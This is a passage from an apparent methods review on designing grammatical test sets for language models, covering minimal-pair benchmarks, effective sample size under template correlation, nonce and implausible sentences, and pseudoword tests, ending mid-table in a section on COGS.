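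Duplicates and mislabelled files are easy to prevent but still reach publication. In a set of 1,711 pairs in Quebec French, Tang and Qu found 18 whose two sentences were identical. The released files also had the grammatical and ungrammatical fields swapped. Anyone who trusted the field names would have scored a model with 90% accuracy at 10%.

Repetition is harder to see in a large set. White and Arase counted 2,607 different content words in BLiMP, but some occur so often that the set is only as varied as one that uses 441 words equally often. The 20 most frequent words account for 14.3% of all occurrences.

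Sentences with the same number of words can also differ in tokens. BLiMP measures length in vocabulary entries, so "visit" and "drop by" both count as one. Warstadt and colleagues report that such differences are generally random across the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Rare words add to the problem because tokenizers split them into more pieces. White and Arase's sentences average just under eight words at every level of frequency, but the average number of tokens rises from 9.7 with common words to 14.0 with the rarest. A builder should run each model's tokenizer over the items and check that the ungrammatical sentences do not systematically have more tokens.

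### Where the sentences can come from

Templates give the most control, because the researcher can produce all the conditions in equal numbers, including combinations that rarely occur in real text. But the sentences are often stilted and cover a narrow range. For example, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) point out in *BLiMPPI* that BLiMP's 7,000 pairs on negative polarity items contain only one such item, "ever".

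One project edited real sentences from treebanks (grammatically annotated collections of text) instead of filling in templates. Its program finds a polarity item, such as "anymore", uses the annotation to find the word that permits it, and removes or replaces that word. "She does not drink milk anymore" becomes the ungrammatical "*She drinks milk anymore". This produced 12,866 pairs in 33 languages, with far more varied wording than templates allow.

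But the researcher cannot control how many suitable sentences there are. Russian has 4,199 pairs and Indonesian has six. English has 212, and twelve multilingual models scored from 98.1% to 99.1% on them, a difference of two pairs. Seven models in White and Arase's study averaged 75.6% on template-made polarity items with common words. The two sets test different contrasts, so the source of the sentences may explain only part of the gap in scores.

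Editing also introduces errors. When people reviewed samples in 17 languages, they rejected 9.6% of the pairs they judged, and 30% of those in English. The samples deliberately included pairs on which models had the strongest preferences, so the rate in the whole set may differ. Most problems came from the source sentences, which were already odd or contained idioms. Deleting "not" also reverses what a sentence claims, so the two versions may differ in plausibility as well as grammar.

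Language models can now write test sentences. For *BLiMP-RO*, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a few examples and had it write 6,000 Romanian pairs on 50 grammatical phenomena. Two or three people checked each pair, and only 58 failed. This takes much less work than writing by hand, and the model can follow instructions that are hard to express as template slots.

But such sentences may favor the models under test. Four pretrained models scored 3 to 9 points higher on the model-written pairs than on 493 pairs written by linguists. Small networks that Popa and colleagues trained on at most 10 million words mostly scored slightly lower on the model-written pairs, so those pairs were not easier in general. A likely explanation is that a language model tends to write sentences to which other large models also assign high probability.

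Using a model to remove bad items carries a similar risk. Tang and Qu had models check pairs in English and Quebec French, then tested ten other models on the pairs whose labels people supported. Accuracy was 18.9 points lower on pairs that the checking model had flagged than on those it had accepted. Deleting the flagged pairs raised accuracy by 5.6 points because it removed good items that were hard for models, while deleting the same number at random made no difference. Tang and Qu recommend that people review flagged pairs before deleting them.

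Templates remain the best basis for a test that has to hold plausibility constant. A second set of edited or model-written sentences is useful for checking that the result also holds for more natural wording.

### Why 10,000 items are not 10,000 observations

Items from the same template share their structure and most of their function words, so a model that gets one wrong will probably get others wrong for the same reason. The within-template correlation, ρ (rho), measures this tendency. It is 0 when results on two items from one template are no more alike than results on items from different templates, and 1 when the model gets all the items of a template right or all of them wrong.

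Suppose there are *k* templates with *m* items each, and the result for a single item has variance σ². If all the items were independent, the variance of the average score would be σ²/(*km*). But each item is correlated with the *m* − 1 others from its template, which raises the variance to

σ² / (km) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective number of items is the number of independent items that would give the same variance:

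n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 10 templates of 1,000 items each and a correlation of 0.1 between items from the same template, the effective sample size is 10,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1), or about 99. For a model with 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Treating the 10,000 items as independent would give a margin of about 0.8 percentage points.

| Templates | Items per template | Total items | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 |
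|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 92 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 917 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 5,263 |

With ten templates, the effective number of items cannexceed 10 / 0.1 = 100, however many sentences the program generates. Using 100 templates for the same total number of sentences raises the effective number about ninefold.

A correlation of 0.1 is low for material of this kind. In White and Arase's set with common words, the seven models' average accuracy is 77.5%, with a standard deviation of 19 points across the 67 paradigms. The correlation is roughly the variance between paradigms divided by the total variance, here 0.19² / (0.775 × 0.225), or about 0.2. At that value, 67,000 pairs give only as much information as a little over 300 independent pairs.

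The paradigms are not fully independent of each other either. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) identified, for each paradigm in each of seven models, the 1% of internal units that responded most strongly to the difference between good and bad sentences. The two paradigms on determiners and nouns described above shared 86% of these units, while some unrelated paradigms shared almost none. This is indirect evidence of dependence, since two paradigms can share units without producing the same errors.

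The correction matters when the researcher wants to generalise beyond the templates, for example to claim that a model has learned agreement. If the researcher only wants to report accuracy on these ten templates, 10,000 items are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point.

### What to vary first and how to analyse the results

A researcher with limited time should write more templates before adding more words. When White and Arase replaced common words with very rare ones, overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. Changing the template can make a far larger difference, even when the rule stays the same:

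- Danielle finds out that/*who many organizations have alarmed Chad.
- Nina has learned who/*that most men sound like.

The seven models averaged 96.0% on pairs like the one about Danielle, made with common words, and 24.7% on pairs like the one about Nina. A model that simply prefers "that" to a question word would show this pattern. A researcher who used only the Danielle template would conclude that the models had nearly mastered the rule, and putting new nouns and verbs in that template would not reveal the mistake.

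This advice has an exception when the contrast depends on a particular word, as in "Julia wasn't fun/*unlikely to talk to". When White and Arase put other common words into this template, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 46.8%. Some of the new ungrammatical sentences contained the familiar phrase "supposed to", which made them more probable. For such constructions, a test set should vary the word that the contrast depends on as much as it varies the template.

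To test agreement, the researcher might first vary what comes between the subject and the verb. Warstadt and colleagues used "The sisters bake", "The sisters of Cheryl bake" and "The sisters who met Cheryl bake". The researcher could then vary the verb and the position of the clause in a longer sentence.

The analysis should treat the template as the unit, and one simple way to do this is to resample by template. From ten templates, the computer draws ten at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates accuracy on all their items. It repeats the draw and the calculation several thousand times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of results as the margin of error. To compare two models, it calculates the difference in their accuracy on the same draw each time.

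Tang and Qu resampled individual pairs instead, which can make the margin too narrow. But they also repeated their analysis with each grammatical phenomenon left out in turn, and the 18.9-point gap stayed between 17.5 and 20.3 points. This is a quick way to check that no single phenomenon produces the whole result.

A mixed-effects model uses more of the information. For the template with the kettles and melons, and others like it, the researcher could fit

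y = β₀ + β₁x + uₜ + vₜx + w + e

Here *y* is the gap in log-probability between the good and bad sentences, and *x* is 0 if the two nouns have the same number and 1 if they differ. β₀ is the average gap when the nouns match, and β₁ is the average effect of a mismatch, which the researcher wants to estimate. *uₜ* allows template *t* to be easier or harder than average, and *vₜ* allows the effect of a mismatch to be larger or smaller in that template. *w* is the effect of the subject noun, and *e* is the remaining variation.

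Leaving out *vₜ* would mean assuming that the mismatch has the same effect in every template, which would again make the margin of error too small. With only ten templates, neither resampling nor a mixed-effects model can estimate the variation between them precisely, so the researcher should also publish the result for each template separately.

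## Meaningless and implausible sentences made of real words

Even when a template keeps the wording the same in both versions of an item, the words themselves can contain clues. In "The dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model can get the verb right because it associates barking with dogs. Researchers can remove this clue in two ways while still using real words. They can replace the content words at random, so that the sentence makes no sense and world knowledge doesn't help, or they can rearrange the words so that world knowledge leads to the wrong answer.

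### Neutral and opposed items

| Kind of item | Beginning of the sentence | Verb by the rule | Verb by world knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | The dogs in the neighbourhood often | bark | bark |
| Neutral | The spoons in the decade often | vote | no preference |
| Opposed | The neighbourhood with the dogs often | barks | bark |

World knowledge favours the right answer in a supportive item, neither answer in a neutral item, and the wrong answer in an opposed item. A model that relied only on its associations with each noun would score close to 100% on supportive items, 50% on neutral ones and 0% on opposed ones. A model that used only the rule would get all of them right.

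Opposed items therefore separate the two explanations most clearly, but failures on them are harder to interpret. A model may have learned the rule and still give the wrong verb a higher probability because the association is strong. Neutral items are better for testing whether a model has learned a rule at all, while opposed items test whether it follows the rule when the rule conflicts with what is usual in the world.

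In the table's opposed example, "dogs" is also the noun closest to the verb, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would fail too. A neutral item with the same structure, such as "The decade with the spoons often votes", would show how much of the failure comes from word position.

### Replacing the content words at random

In 2018 Gulordava and colleagues made neutral items from real sentences in English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian. They called the results nonce sentences. The procedure had five steps:

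1. Search a treebank for constructions in which two words always agree in number, such as a subject and its verb. Keep those with at least ten singular and ten plural examples, and only sentences with at least three words between the two.
2. Replace each content word with a random word from the treebank that has the same part of speech and the same grammatical features, for example a singular noun with another singular noun. Leave words such as "the", "for" and "and" in place.
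3. Exclude any replacement that occurs as a different part of speech more than 10% of the time. English has many such words, because a plural noun often looks like a singular verb.
4. Repeat the replacement to get nine nonce versions of each sentence.
5. Give the model the sentence up to the second of the two agreeing words, and compare the probabilities of its singular and plural forms.

"It presents the case for marriage equality and states", for example, became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The last verb has to agree with "it", so "finds" should be more probable than "find". Knowledge about shuttles or insurance doesn't help in choosing between the two forms.

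Gulordava and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older type of network, on Wikipedia text and tested them. They compared the LSTMs with a baseline that always picks whichever of the two forms appears more often in the training text.

| Language | Original sentences | LSTM, original (%) | LSTM, nonce (%) | Frequency baseline, original (%) | Frequency baseline, nonce (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 65.9 | 42.5 |
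| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 67.8 | 63.1 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 60.2 | 54.0 |

At the time, this was good evidence that networks trained only to predict words had learned something about agreement that did not depend on meaning. A model that used only the four preceding words scored 43.4% on the English nonce sentences and 52.8% on the Italian ones, so short word sequences could not explain the LSTMs' results.

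### Why the English average misleads

The loss of meaning may not account for all of the LSTM's drop in English from 81.0% to 74.1%, because the procedure also replaced the verb under test. The correct form was the more frequent one in 65.9% of the original sentences but only 42.5% of the nonce sentences, which made the nonce items harder for a reason unrelated to meaning. The LSTM's lead over the baseline of always choosing the more frequent form grew from 15.1 to 31.6 points. In Italian the baseline hardly changed, so the drop of 6.6 points there is better evidence that losing the meaning made the task harder.

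The English average also combines two constructions whose scores moved in opposite directions. Accuracy fell from 89.6% on the original sentences to 68.7% on the nonsense versions when a clause separated the subject from its verb, as in "the girl the boys like is". It rose from 67.5% to 82.5% when the sentence joined two verbs that share a subject. Gulordava and colleagues attribute the low original score to sentences such as "if you have any questions or need", where "needs" is also acceptable, as a noun. Random replacement happened to remove many of these ambiguities.

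The published averages imply that 25 of the original sentences had the first construction and 16 had the second. If those counts had been swapped, average accuracy would have risen from 76.1% to 77.1%, even with the same accuracy on each construction.

The test also had only 41 original sentences, so the drop of 6.9 points corresponds to fewer than three of them. The 95% margin of error for a score of 81% on that many sentences is about 12 points. Making nine nonce versions of each sentence adds little precision, because the versions are not independent observations.

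A researcher who repeats this experiment should make the nonce versions by replacing only the words around the verb under test, and should report the results separately for each construction.

### How people did on the Italian sentences

Gulordava and colleagues also gave the Italian sentences to native speakers, who read each one up to the missing word and chose between its singular and plural forms. Each sentence received 9.5 judgments on average. People who often made mistakes on other, unambiguous sentences were excluded, which probably raised the human scores a little.

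People scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonce ones, a drop of 6.1 points. The LSTM's drop was similar, at 6.6 points. Without the human results, this drop could have been mistaken for evidence that the network relied on meaning in a way that speakers of the language do not.

Some of the difficulty comes from ambiguity in the items. One nonce phrase translates as "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", with the adjective last in the Italian. The intended answer was the singular, to agree with "orchard", but both the people and the LSTM chose the plural, which is equally grammatical because the adjective can also describe "rules". In sentences with this construction, human accuracy fell from 91.5% to 79.4%, and the LSTM's fell from 98.5% to 76.9%.

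Readers often use meaning to decide which of two possible structures a sentence has. If the researcher removes the meaning, a sentence that was clear in practice can become ambiguous, and the answer marked wrong may be right. Replacing words at random is safest in sentences that allow only one structure whatever the words are.

### Keeping the nonsense grammatical

"It stays the shuttle" is arguably ungrammatical as well as meaningless, because "stay" does not normally take an object of this kind. The 2018 procedure matched the form of each word but did not account for which objects and clauses a verb allows.

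Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) fixed this in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* with a method called SPUD, which they applied to Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. SPUD replaces a word only with one that has occurred in the same syntactic context elsewhere in the treebank. The two words must have the same part of speech, the same relation to the word they depend on, and the same kinds of words depending on them. A verb with a subject and an object can therefore be replaced only by another verb that has appeared with both. Other rules handle details of each language, such as changing "an" to "a" when "bicycle" replaces "apple". Native speakers reviewed samples of at least 100 sentence pairs over two or three rounds, and the researchers revised the rules each time.

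They then asked people to judge sentences from both methods without telling them which was which.

| Language | Sentences | Raters | SPUD rated grammatical (%) | 2018 method rated grammatical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 153 | 2 | 72.5 | 9.5 |
| English | 39 | 2 | 78.2 | 35.9 |
| French | 30 | 1 | 86.7 | 0 |

SPUD is clearly better, though there were few raters, and those who judged the same sentences agreed only moderately. More than a fifth of its English sentences and more than a quarter of its German ones were still not judged grammatical, so careful replacement does not guarantee an acceptable sentence.

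The low ratings for the older method do not invalidate the agreement results of 2018. The raters judged whole sentences, and a single fault was enough for rejection. The agreement test used only the words up to the verb, and any fault in those words was the same for both verb forms. But a model may analyse a faulty sentence less well, which would lower its score for reasons other than agreement.

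Arps and colleagues used the SPUD sentences to compare two multilingual models. Nonce sentences were harder to predict for both, but much more so for mGPT, which predicts each word from the preceding ones, than for mBERT, which also uses the words that follow. A larger drop in sentence probability therefore need not mean that a model knows less grammar. It can simply reflect how much of the sentence the model sees when it predicts a word. (Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, also replaced the words in the training text, which tests how models learn.)

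### Whether the sentences are really meaningless

Random combinations of words can make sense by accident, and readers are good at finding that sense. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) took 200 supposedly deviant sentences from five datasets, including BLiMP's "Every pie knows Eva". People rated how much sense each sentence made on a scale from 1 to 7, first alone and then after a short context written by a language model. The average rating rose from about 3.9 to 5.4 with a context. Olsen and Padó classed only 45.5% of the sentences as purely nonsensical when shown alone, and 24.5% when shown with a context. "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" went from the lowest rating to 6 after a context in which, for instance, lightning made the figures in a portrait seem to run.

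The raters agreed only weakly with each other, and none of the five sets replaced words one by one as Gulordava and colleagues did. BLiMP's sentences also received the lowest rating more often than those of any other set. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that odd sentences are meaningless. For a grammar test, whether an imagined situation favours one of the two answers matters more than whether a reader can imagine one at all. The situation did favour one answer in the orchard example, because rules for pedestrians are easier to imagine than a pedestrian orchard.

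Current models can also write nonsense on request. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) describes an informal experiment that asked people and GPT-5 to write grammatical sentences with as little meaning as possible. Other participants rated both sets as equally meaningless. One of GPT-5's sentences was "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Models without the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant could write implausible sentences, such as one about a barking cat, but struggled to write meaningless ones. Someone building a test set could use an assistant model to write varied nonce sentences, but would lose control over which words go into which condition.

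### Effects of word frequency

The English frequency baseline showed that replacing words can change how often the correct answer is also the common one. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (Wei, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) studied this effect with a much larger set. The researchers trained their own versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on English Wikipedia so they could count how often each word appeared in the training text.

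One study replaced the subject and verb in 56 Wikipedia sentences with every combination of 200 nouns and 336 verbs, producing sentences such as "The cities of chaperones play a long history". With singular and plural versions, this gave 200 × 336 × 56 × 2 = 7,526,400 sentences. The researchers had chosen the 56 from 600 candidates, rejecting the others for reasons such as a second clue to whether the subject was singular or plural. Half of the correct answers were singular and half plural, and every verb appeared in both forms, so always choosing a verb's more common form would score exactly 50%.

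BERT made errors on 3.2% of ordinary sentences and 16.8% of nonce ones. Its error rate on nonce sentences was only slightly lower when the noun and verb had occurred together in training (15.6%) than when they had not (17.6%). BERT had therefore learned more than a list of which nouns go with which verbs.

The relative frequency of the two verb forms mattered far more. BERT made errors on 2.2% of nonce sentences when the correct form was at least 16 times as frequent as the wrong one, and on 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as frequent as the correct one. "Combat", for instance, is 102 times as frequent as "combats", partly because it is also a noun.

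These figures are only correlations, so Wei and colleagues retrained BERT on texts in which they controlled the frequencies of 60 verbs. When a verb's singular and plural forms were equally common, errors fell steadily as the number of occurrences of each form rose from one to 10,000. When the frequency of the correct form stayed the same and the wrong form became more common, errors rose. This establishes that word frequency itself affects how often BERT makes errors.

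The two effects seem to have different causes. The researchers trained small classifiers to detect from BERT's internal states whether a subject or verb was singular or plural. For rare verbs, BERT made about as many errors as the classifiers' failure rate would predict. BERT had apparently not learned which form was singular and which was plural, and it needed between 10 and 100 examples of a verb to do so. But when one form was much more common than the other, the classifier could tell whether the correct form was singular or plural, and BERT predicted the common form anyway. The experiments do not show whether BERT had a general rule that frequency overrode.

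A calculation with invented numbers shows why every verb should appear in both forms. Suppose the rule raises the log-probability of the correct form by 3 relative to the wrong one, and frequency raises that of the common form by 5:

| Correct form | Effect of the rule | Effect of frequency | Gap in favour of the correct form |
|---|---|---|---|
| the common one | +3 | +5 | +8 |
| the rare one | +3 | −5 | −2 |

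The model gets one of the two right, the same accuracy as a model that has not learned the agreement rule. But the average gap is 3, which equals the effect of the rule because the frequency effects cancel. If the set contained each verb in only one form, the researcher could not separate the effect of the rule from the effect of frequency.

### Implausible sentences as primes

Researchers can also put the nonsense in a separate sentence, before the one they measure, and see whether it still makes a following sentence of the same structure more probable. In this test of structural priming, the first sentence is called the prime. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, looked for the effect in language models with about 1.3 million template-made pairs of sentences. If the second sentence, the target T, has structure X, then

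priming effect = log P(T | prime with structure X) − log P(T | prime with structure Y)

The two primes had the same content and differed only in structure. For the target "The professor sent the tea to the band", the matching prime was "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and the other was "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". Primes and targets shared no nouns or verbs, and the researchers avoided words with related meanings.

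With sensible primes, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 showed a positive average effect for all four structures tested. The matching prime made the target more probable in 60.5% of cases for active sentences, 81.0% for passives, 65.4% for sentences like the one about the tea, and 72.1% for sentences like "bought an attorney a pie".

The researchers then made the primes implausible by choosing nouns that did not suit the verb, as in "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate". The effect became negative for active sentences and for the "to the band" type, and shrank but remained positive for the other two structures. In earlier experiments, nonsensical primes had worked about as well on people as sensible ones.

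Sinclair and colleagues take this as evidence that structure and plausibility interact in the model, but the negative effects may have another explanation. A negative effect here means that an active target was more probable after a passive prime than after an active one. If nonsensical passives raise the probability of any target that follows, they would increase the measured priming of passives and reduce that of actives. Averaging the two measurements would cancel this bias, as with the verb frequencies above. GPT-2 may therefore have retained more of the structure than the separate results suggest.

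Evidence from the internal states of newer models also suggests that grammaticality and plausibility overlap only slightly. Li and Kim tested their grammaticality classifiers on sets that contrast plausible with implausible sentences or true with false ones. The classifiers succeeded in 11.2% of these combinations, compared with 55.9% when applied to other grammatical contrasts.

### Swapping roles so that world knowledge is wrong

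Random replacement gives neutral items. To make opposed ones, researchers can assign familiar actions to the wrong participants. *CenterBench* is a large example, which Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, built from sentences with clauses nested inside each other:

- Depth 1: The cat that the dog chased meowed.
- Depth 2: The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed.

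All the nouns come first, followed by the verbs in reverse order. To find out who did what, a reader has to match the last noun with the first verb and work outwards. At depth 6 there are seven nouns and seven verbs.

The set has 360 sentences, with 30 plausible and 30 implausible ones at each depth from 1 to 6. Each noun has six questions, for a total of 9,720. To make the implausible sentences, a program started from a list of nouns with typical actions, such as doctors prescribing medicine and police officers making arrests. It gave each noun the verbs of the next one, and gave the last noun the verbs of the first. For example, in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", each man does the other's job.

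Easy questions ask what someone did or who did something to them. Medium ones ask for the number of participants or refer to them indirectly, as in "What did the entity that was seated do?" Hard ones ask for chains of causes and consequences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had these scores at depth 6:

| Questions | Plausible (%) | Implausible (%) | Plausible, with extended reasoning (%) | Implausible, with extended reasoning (%) |
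|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |
| Medium | 55.7 | 57.4 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Hard | 18.0 | 15.6 | 58.8 | 60.8 |

Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models shift from analyzing structure to relying on familiar associations as sentences become more complex. Results on the easy questions seem to support this, since the gap between plausible and implausible sentences grew from 3.8 points at depth 1 to 37.9 at depth 6.

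The other questions give much less support to the idea that the models stopped analysing the structure. Averaged over all six depths, Claude's gap without extended reasoning was 22 points on easy questions and less than one point on both medium and hard ones. These figures are hard to reconcile with the median gap of 26.8 points that the paper reports for Claude. Indirect questions also require the reader to work out who did what, yet the gap on them was only 1.8 points across the three models tested. If the models had stopped analysing the structure, these questions should have shown a large gap too.

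### Whether plausibility explains the CenterBench gap

The two halves of the set differ in more than plausibility. GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences from lists of common nouns and was free to choose verbs that sounded natural. The program assembled the implausible ones from verbs chosen to be distinctive, such as "echolocated". Two sentences of the same depth show the result:

- Plausible: The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over.
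- Implausible: The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied.

In the implausible sentence, "past" and "at" belong to the verbs before them, so the reader also has to work out where one verb ends and the next begins. This would make the sentence harder to follow even if what it described were plausible.

The scoring may have added to the gap. A program compared each response with a model answer, and the researchers checked all its decisions in the plausible half by hand. They corrected the 1.05% that were wrong, most of which involved incomplete but acceptable answers to "What did X do?" They describe no equivalent check of easy questions in the implausible half, although its longer verb phrases leave more room for incomplete answers. Any such scoring errors are unlikely to account for a gap of 38 points, but they would affect the type of question with the largest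 gap.

Extended reasoning reduced Claude's gap on easy questions at depth 6 to 2.7 points but created a 13.1-point gap on medium questions, half of which only ask how many participants there are. Plausibility should hardly matter for counting. One possible reason for the gap is that the model counts the extra nouns in phrases such as "delivered mail" and "prescribed medicine to".

Madhusudan and colleagues anticipate the objection about different words. They reply that familiar word combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible, so the test is meant to break them. They add that it would be very hard to find enough clearly implausible actions for the nouns in the plausible sentences. The first reply is reasonable for associations between words, but it does not cover rare verbs or stray prepositions. A simple answer to the second is to have the same program produce another set in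 which each noun keeps its own verbs, such as "The doctor that the police officer that the lawyer cross-examined arrested diagnosed". Over many sentences, both sets would then use the same nouns and verbs equally often.

The comparison with people is too small to be conclusive. It had 24 participants and eight sentences, one plausible and one implausible at each depth from 1 to 4. For each sentence, three people answered six questions each, so every score is based on 18 answers. Accuracy on the plausible sentences was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% at depths 1 to 4. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that people may use different strategies when meaning and structure conflict, but the depth-3 sentence may just have been difficult.

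### Swapping roles with the same words

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, kept the vocabulary the same by swapping the participants within a sentence. "The bartender blended the cocktail" became "The cocktail blended the bartender". Each version was followed by two unrelated clauses and then a yes-or-no question, such as "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" World knowledge gives the right answer for the original sentence but the wrong one for the swapped sentence.

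Seven models read sentences under three conditions: normally, with numbers and arithmetic signs inserted between the words, or with the same insertions and an instruction to solve the sums. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, stayed close to 100% accuracy throughout, but in four of six constructions they made significantly more errors on implausible sentences when they also had to do the arithmetic. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with larger drops. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 mostly lost accuracy on implausible sentences once the insertions appeared, whether or not they had to solve the sums.

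Errors were especially common when a small word determined the roles, as in "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". These results are good evidence that plausibility can influence comprehension when a task becomes harder. They do not show how often models make these mistakes in general, because the researchers included only models that scored at least 70% on implausible sentences in the normal condition. The researchers also dropped constructions on which a model scored below 80%, which removed two constructions for every model.

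After similar exclusions, 14 people remained in a comparison group. When they read normally, they correctly answered 95% of questions about plausible sentences and 92% of questions about implausible ones. When they also did the arithmetic, they answered 82% and 75% correctly. Emura and Sugawara interpret the wider gap as a sign that people relied more on plausibility.

A simple calculation suggests another explanation for most of the change. Suppose that on each question a person either analyses the sentence correctly, goes by plausibility, or guesses and is right half the time. Let *a*, *p* and *g* be the shares of the three, which add up to 1 and are the same for both kinds of sentence. Then

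accuracy on plausible sentences = a + p + g/2

accuracy on implausible sentences = a + g/2

The difference between the two scores is *p*, and *g* is twice the error rate on plausible sentences.

| Condition | Correct analysis | Plausibility | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reading | 87% | 3% | 10% |
| Reading with arithmetic | 57% | 7% | 36% |

On these assumptions, the share of answers based on plausibility rose by four points, and the share that were guesses rose by 26. Most of the additional errors on implausible sentences would then have nothing to do with world knowledge. Without the plausible sentences for comparison, a researcher could have wrongly attributed all of these errors to a conflict between grammar and meaning.

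## Invented words

Real words keep their usual meanings even in a nonsensical sentence, and readers can often imagine a situation that fits. Researchers can avoid this problem by using pseudowords, invented words that follow the spelling patterns of the language. A model cannot have stored facts about a word it has never encountered, so if it uses the word correctly, it has probably applied a rule. But the model still gets some information from a pseudoword's spelling, its place in the sentence and often its ending.

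### From the wug test to pseudoword generators

The psychologist Jean Berko introduced the method in 1958 to find out whether children learn rules for word endings or only memorise forms. She showed each child an imaginary creature and said "This is a wug", then showed two and had the child complete "Now there are two ...". Children who answered "wugs" must have formed the plural themselves, because they could not have memorised it.

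Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, gave a written version to 160 adults and six models in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. Five of the models were about as accurate as people across the four languages, and more accurate in English, where people averaged 84.8%. BERT, the sixth model, failed almost completely, giving answers such as "tree" and "child", probably because it filled the gap with a single entry from its vocabulary, which would not include the plural of an invented word.

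The choice of words may explain some of the human errors. The researchers changed the first consonant of real words to make "fomputer" and "watellite", and some people answered with "computer" or "satellites". Others gave "sungi" as the plural of "sungus", presumably by analogy with "fungi". A model could also treat "fomputer" as a misspelling, so the answer "fomputers" is weak evidence that the model has a general rule for plurals.

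Pseudoword generators and databases give researchers more control over such resemblances. Wuggy, which Emmanuel Keuleers and Marc Brysbaert released in 2010, takes a real word and returns invented ones that sound natural in the language. The ARC Nonword Database has 358,534 one-syllable English pseudowords. Researchers often measure resemblance by counting neighbours, the real words that differ from a pseudoword in one letter. "Bocket" has several, including "pocket", "rocket" and "socket", while "grolk" has none.

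### Three ways to give a model a new word

For each token in a text, a model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Researchers can introduce a new word in three ways:

| Method | Example | Information that remains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell it with existing tokens | "bahufowu" | associations of the pieces, resemblance to real words, any ending | the number of tokens varies, and the word may occur in the training text |
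| Add a new token | one new vocabulary entry | any separate ending, and the position of the embedding relative to those of real words | the embedding may be unlike anything the model has processed |
| Define it in the context | "A wug is a robin" | everything the model has learned about robins | simple association can give the right answer |

Token count matters most when the researcher compares two forms of the pseudoword. "Wugs" will often have one more token than "wug", which lowers the probability of the string. It is safer to use the same pseudoword in both versions of the sentence and measure the probability of a real word after it, such as "is" or "are" after "the wugs".

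An invented word added to the vocabulary as a new token is always a single token and has no spelling. But researchers have to choose the initial values of its embedding, which determine the real words it most resembles. These values can be random or close to the average of the existing embeddings. Brief training on a few sentences then adjusts them. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers cannot use it on models that companies offer only as a service.

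Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, measured how much spelling and endings contribute. They trained a small model on 16 million words of Wikipedia and tested it on nouns that it had never encountered. The table gives its accuracy on three kinds of agreement, where guessing would score 50%:

| Form of the new noun | "themselves" or "itself" (%) | "this" or "these" (%) | Number of the verb (%) |
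|---|---|---|---|
| New token, no plural ending | 57.5 | 47.0 | 62.2 |
| New token, plural in "-s" | 59.0 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Wuggy pseudoword, plural in "-s" | 81.3 | 89.8 | 85.9 |

Without an ending, an invented noun does not show whether it is singular or plural, so a score near 50% does not mean the model has failed. Adding only the ending raised accuracy on "this" and "these" by 33.5 points but hardly helped with "themselves". A natural spelling added a further 22 points on "themselves", so the familiar pieces gave the model information that the new token did not. A test of agreement should keep the ending, since recognising it is part of the rule, but a test of whether a model can learn a noun's number from other sentences should leave it out.

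### When a new word is already familiar

Some tests treat real words as new because the test's training sentences restrict where those words appear. *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) compares this to running Berko's test with "slug" instead of "wug". A child who answers "slugs" may have heard that word before.

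COGS is a test in which models translate sentences into logical formulas. The word "hedgehog" occurs once in the training sentences, as a subject, and the model later has to interpret it as an object. This is a fair test for a model trained only on the COGS sentences. But T5, a model from 2019, had already been trained on a trillion tokens of web text, which almost certainly included the word as an object.

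The researchers replaced such words either with new tokens or with invented spellings that they had confirmed were absent from T5's training text. They then trained T5 on the COGS sentences until it had learned every example that contained a replaced word. Overall accuracy on the generalisation test fell from 83% to 64–69% with invented spellings and to 6–32% with new tokens. They concluded that earlier studies had overestimated how well pretrained models generalise.

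Another of their results complicates this conclusion. They also tested the replaced words in new sentences of the same kind as the training example, such as those with "hedgehog" as the subject:

| Form of the word | Familiar kind of context (%) | New kind of context (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real word | 97.3 | 96.3 |
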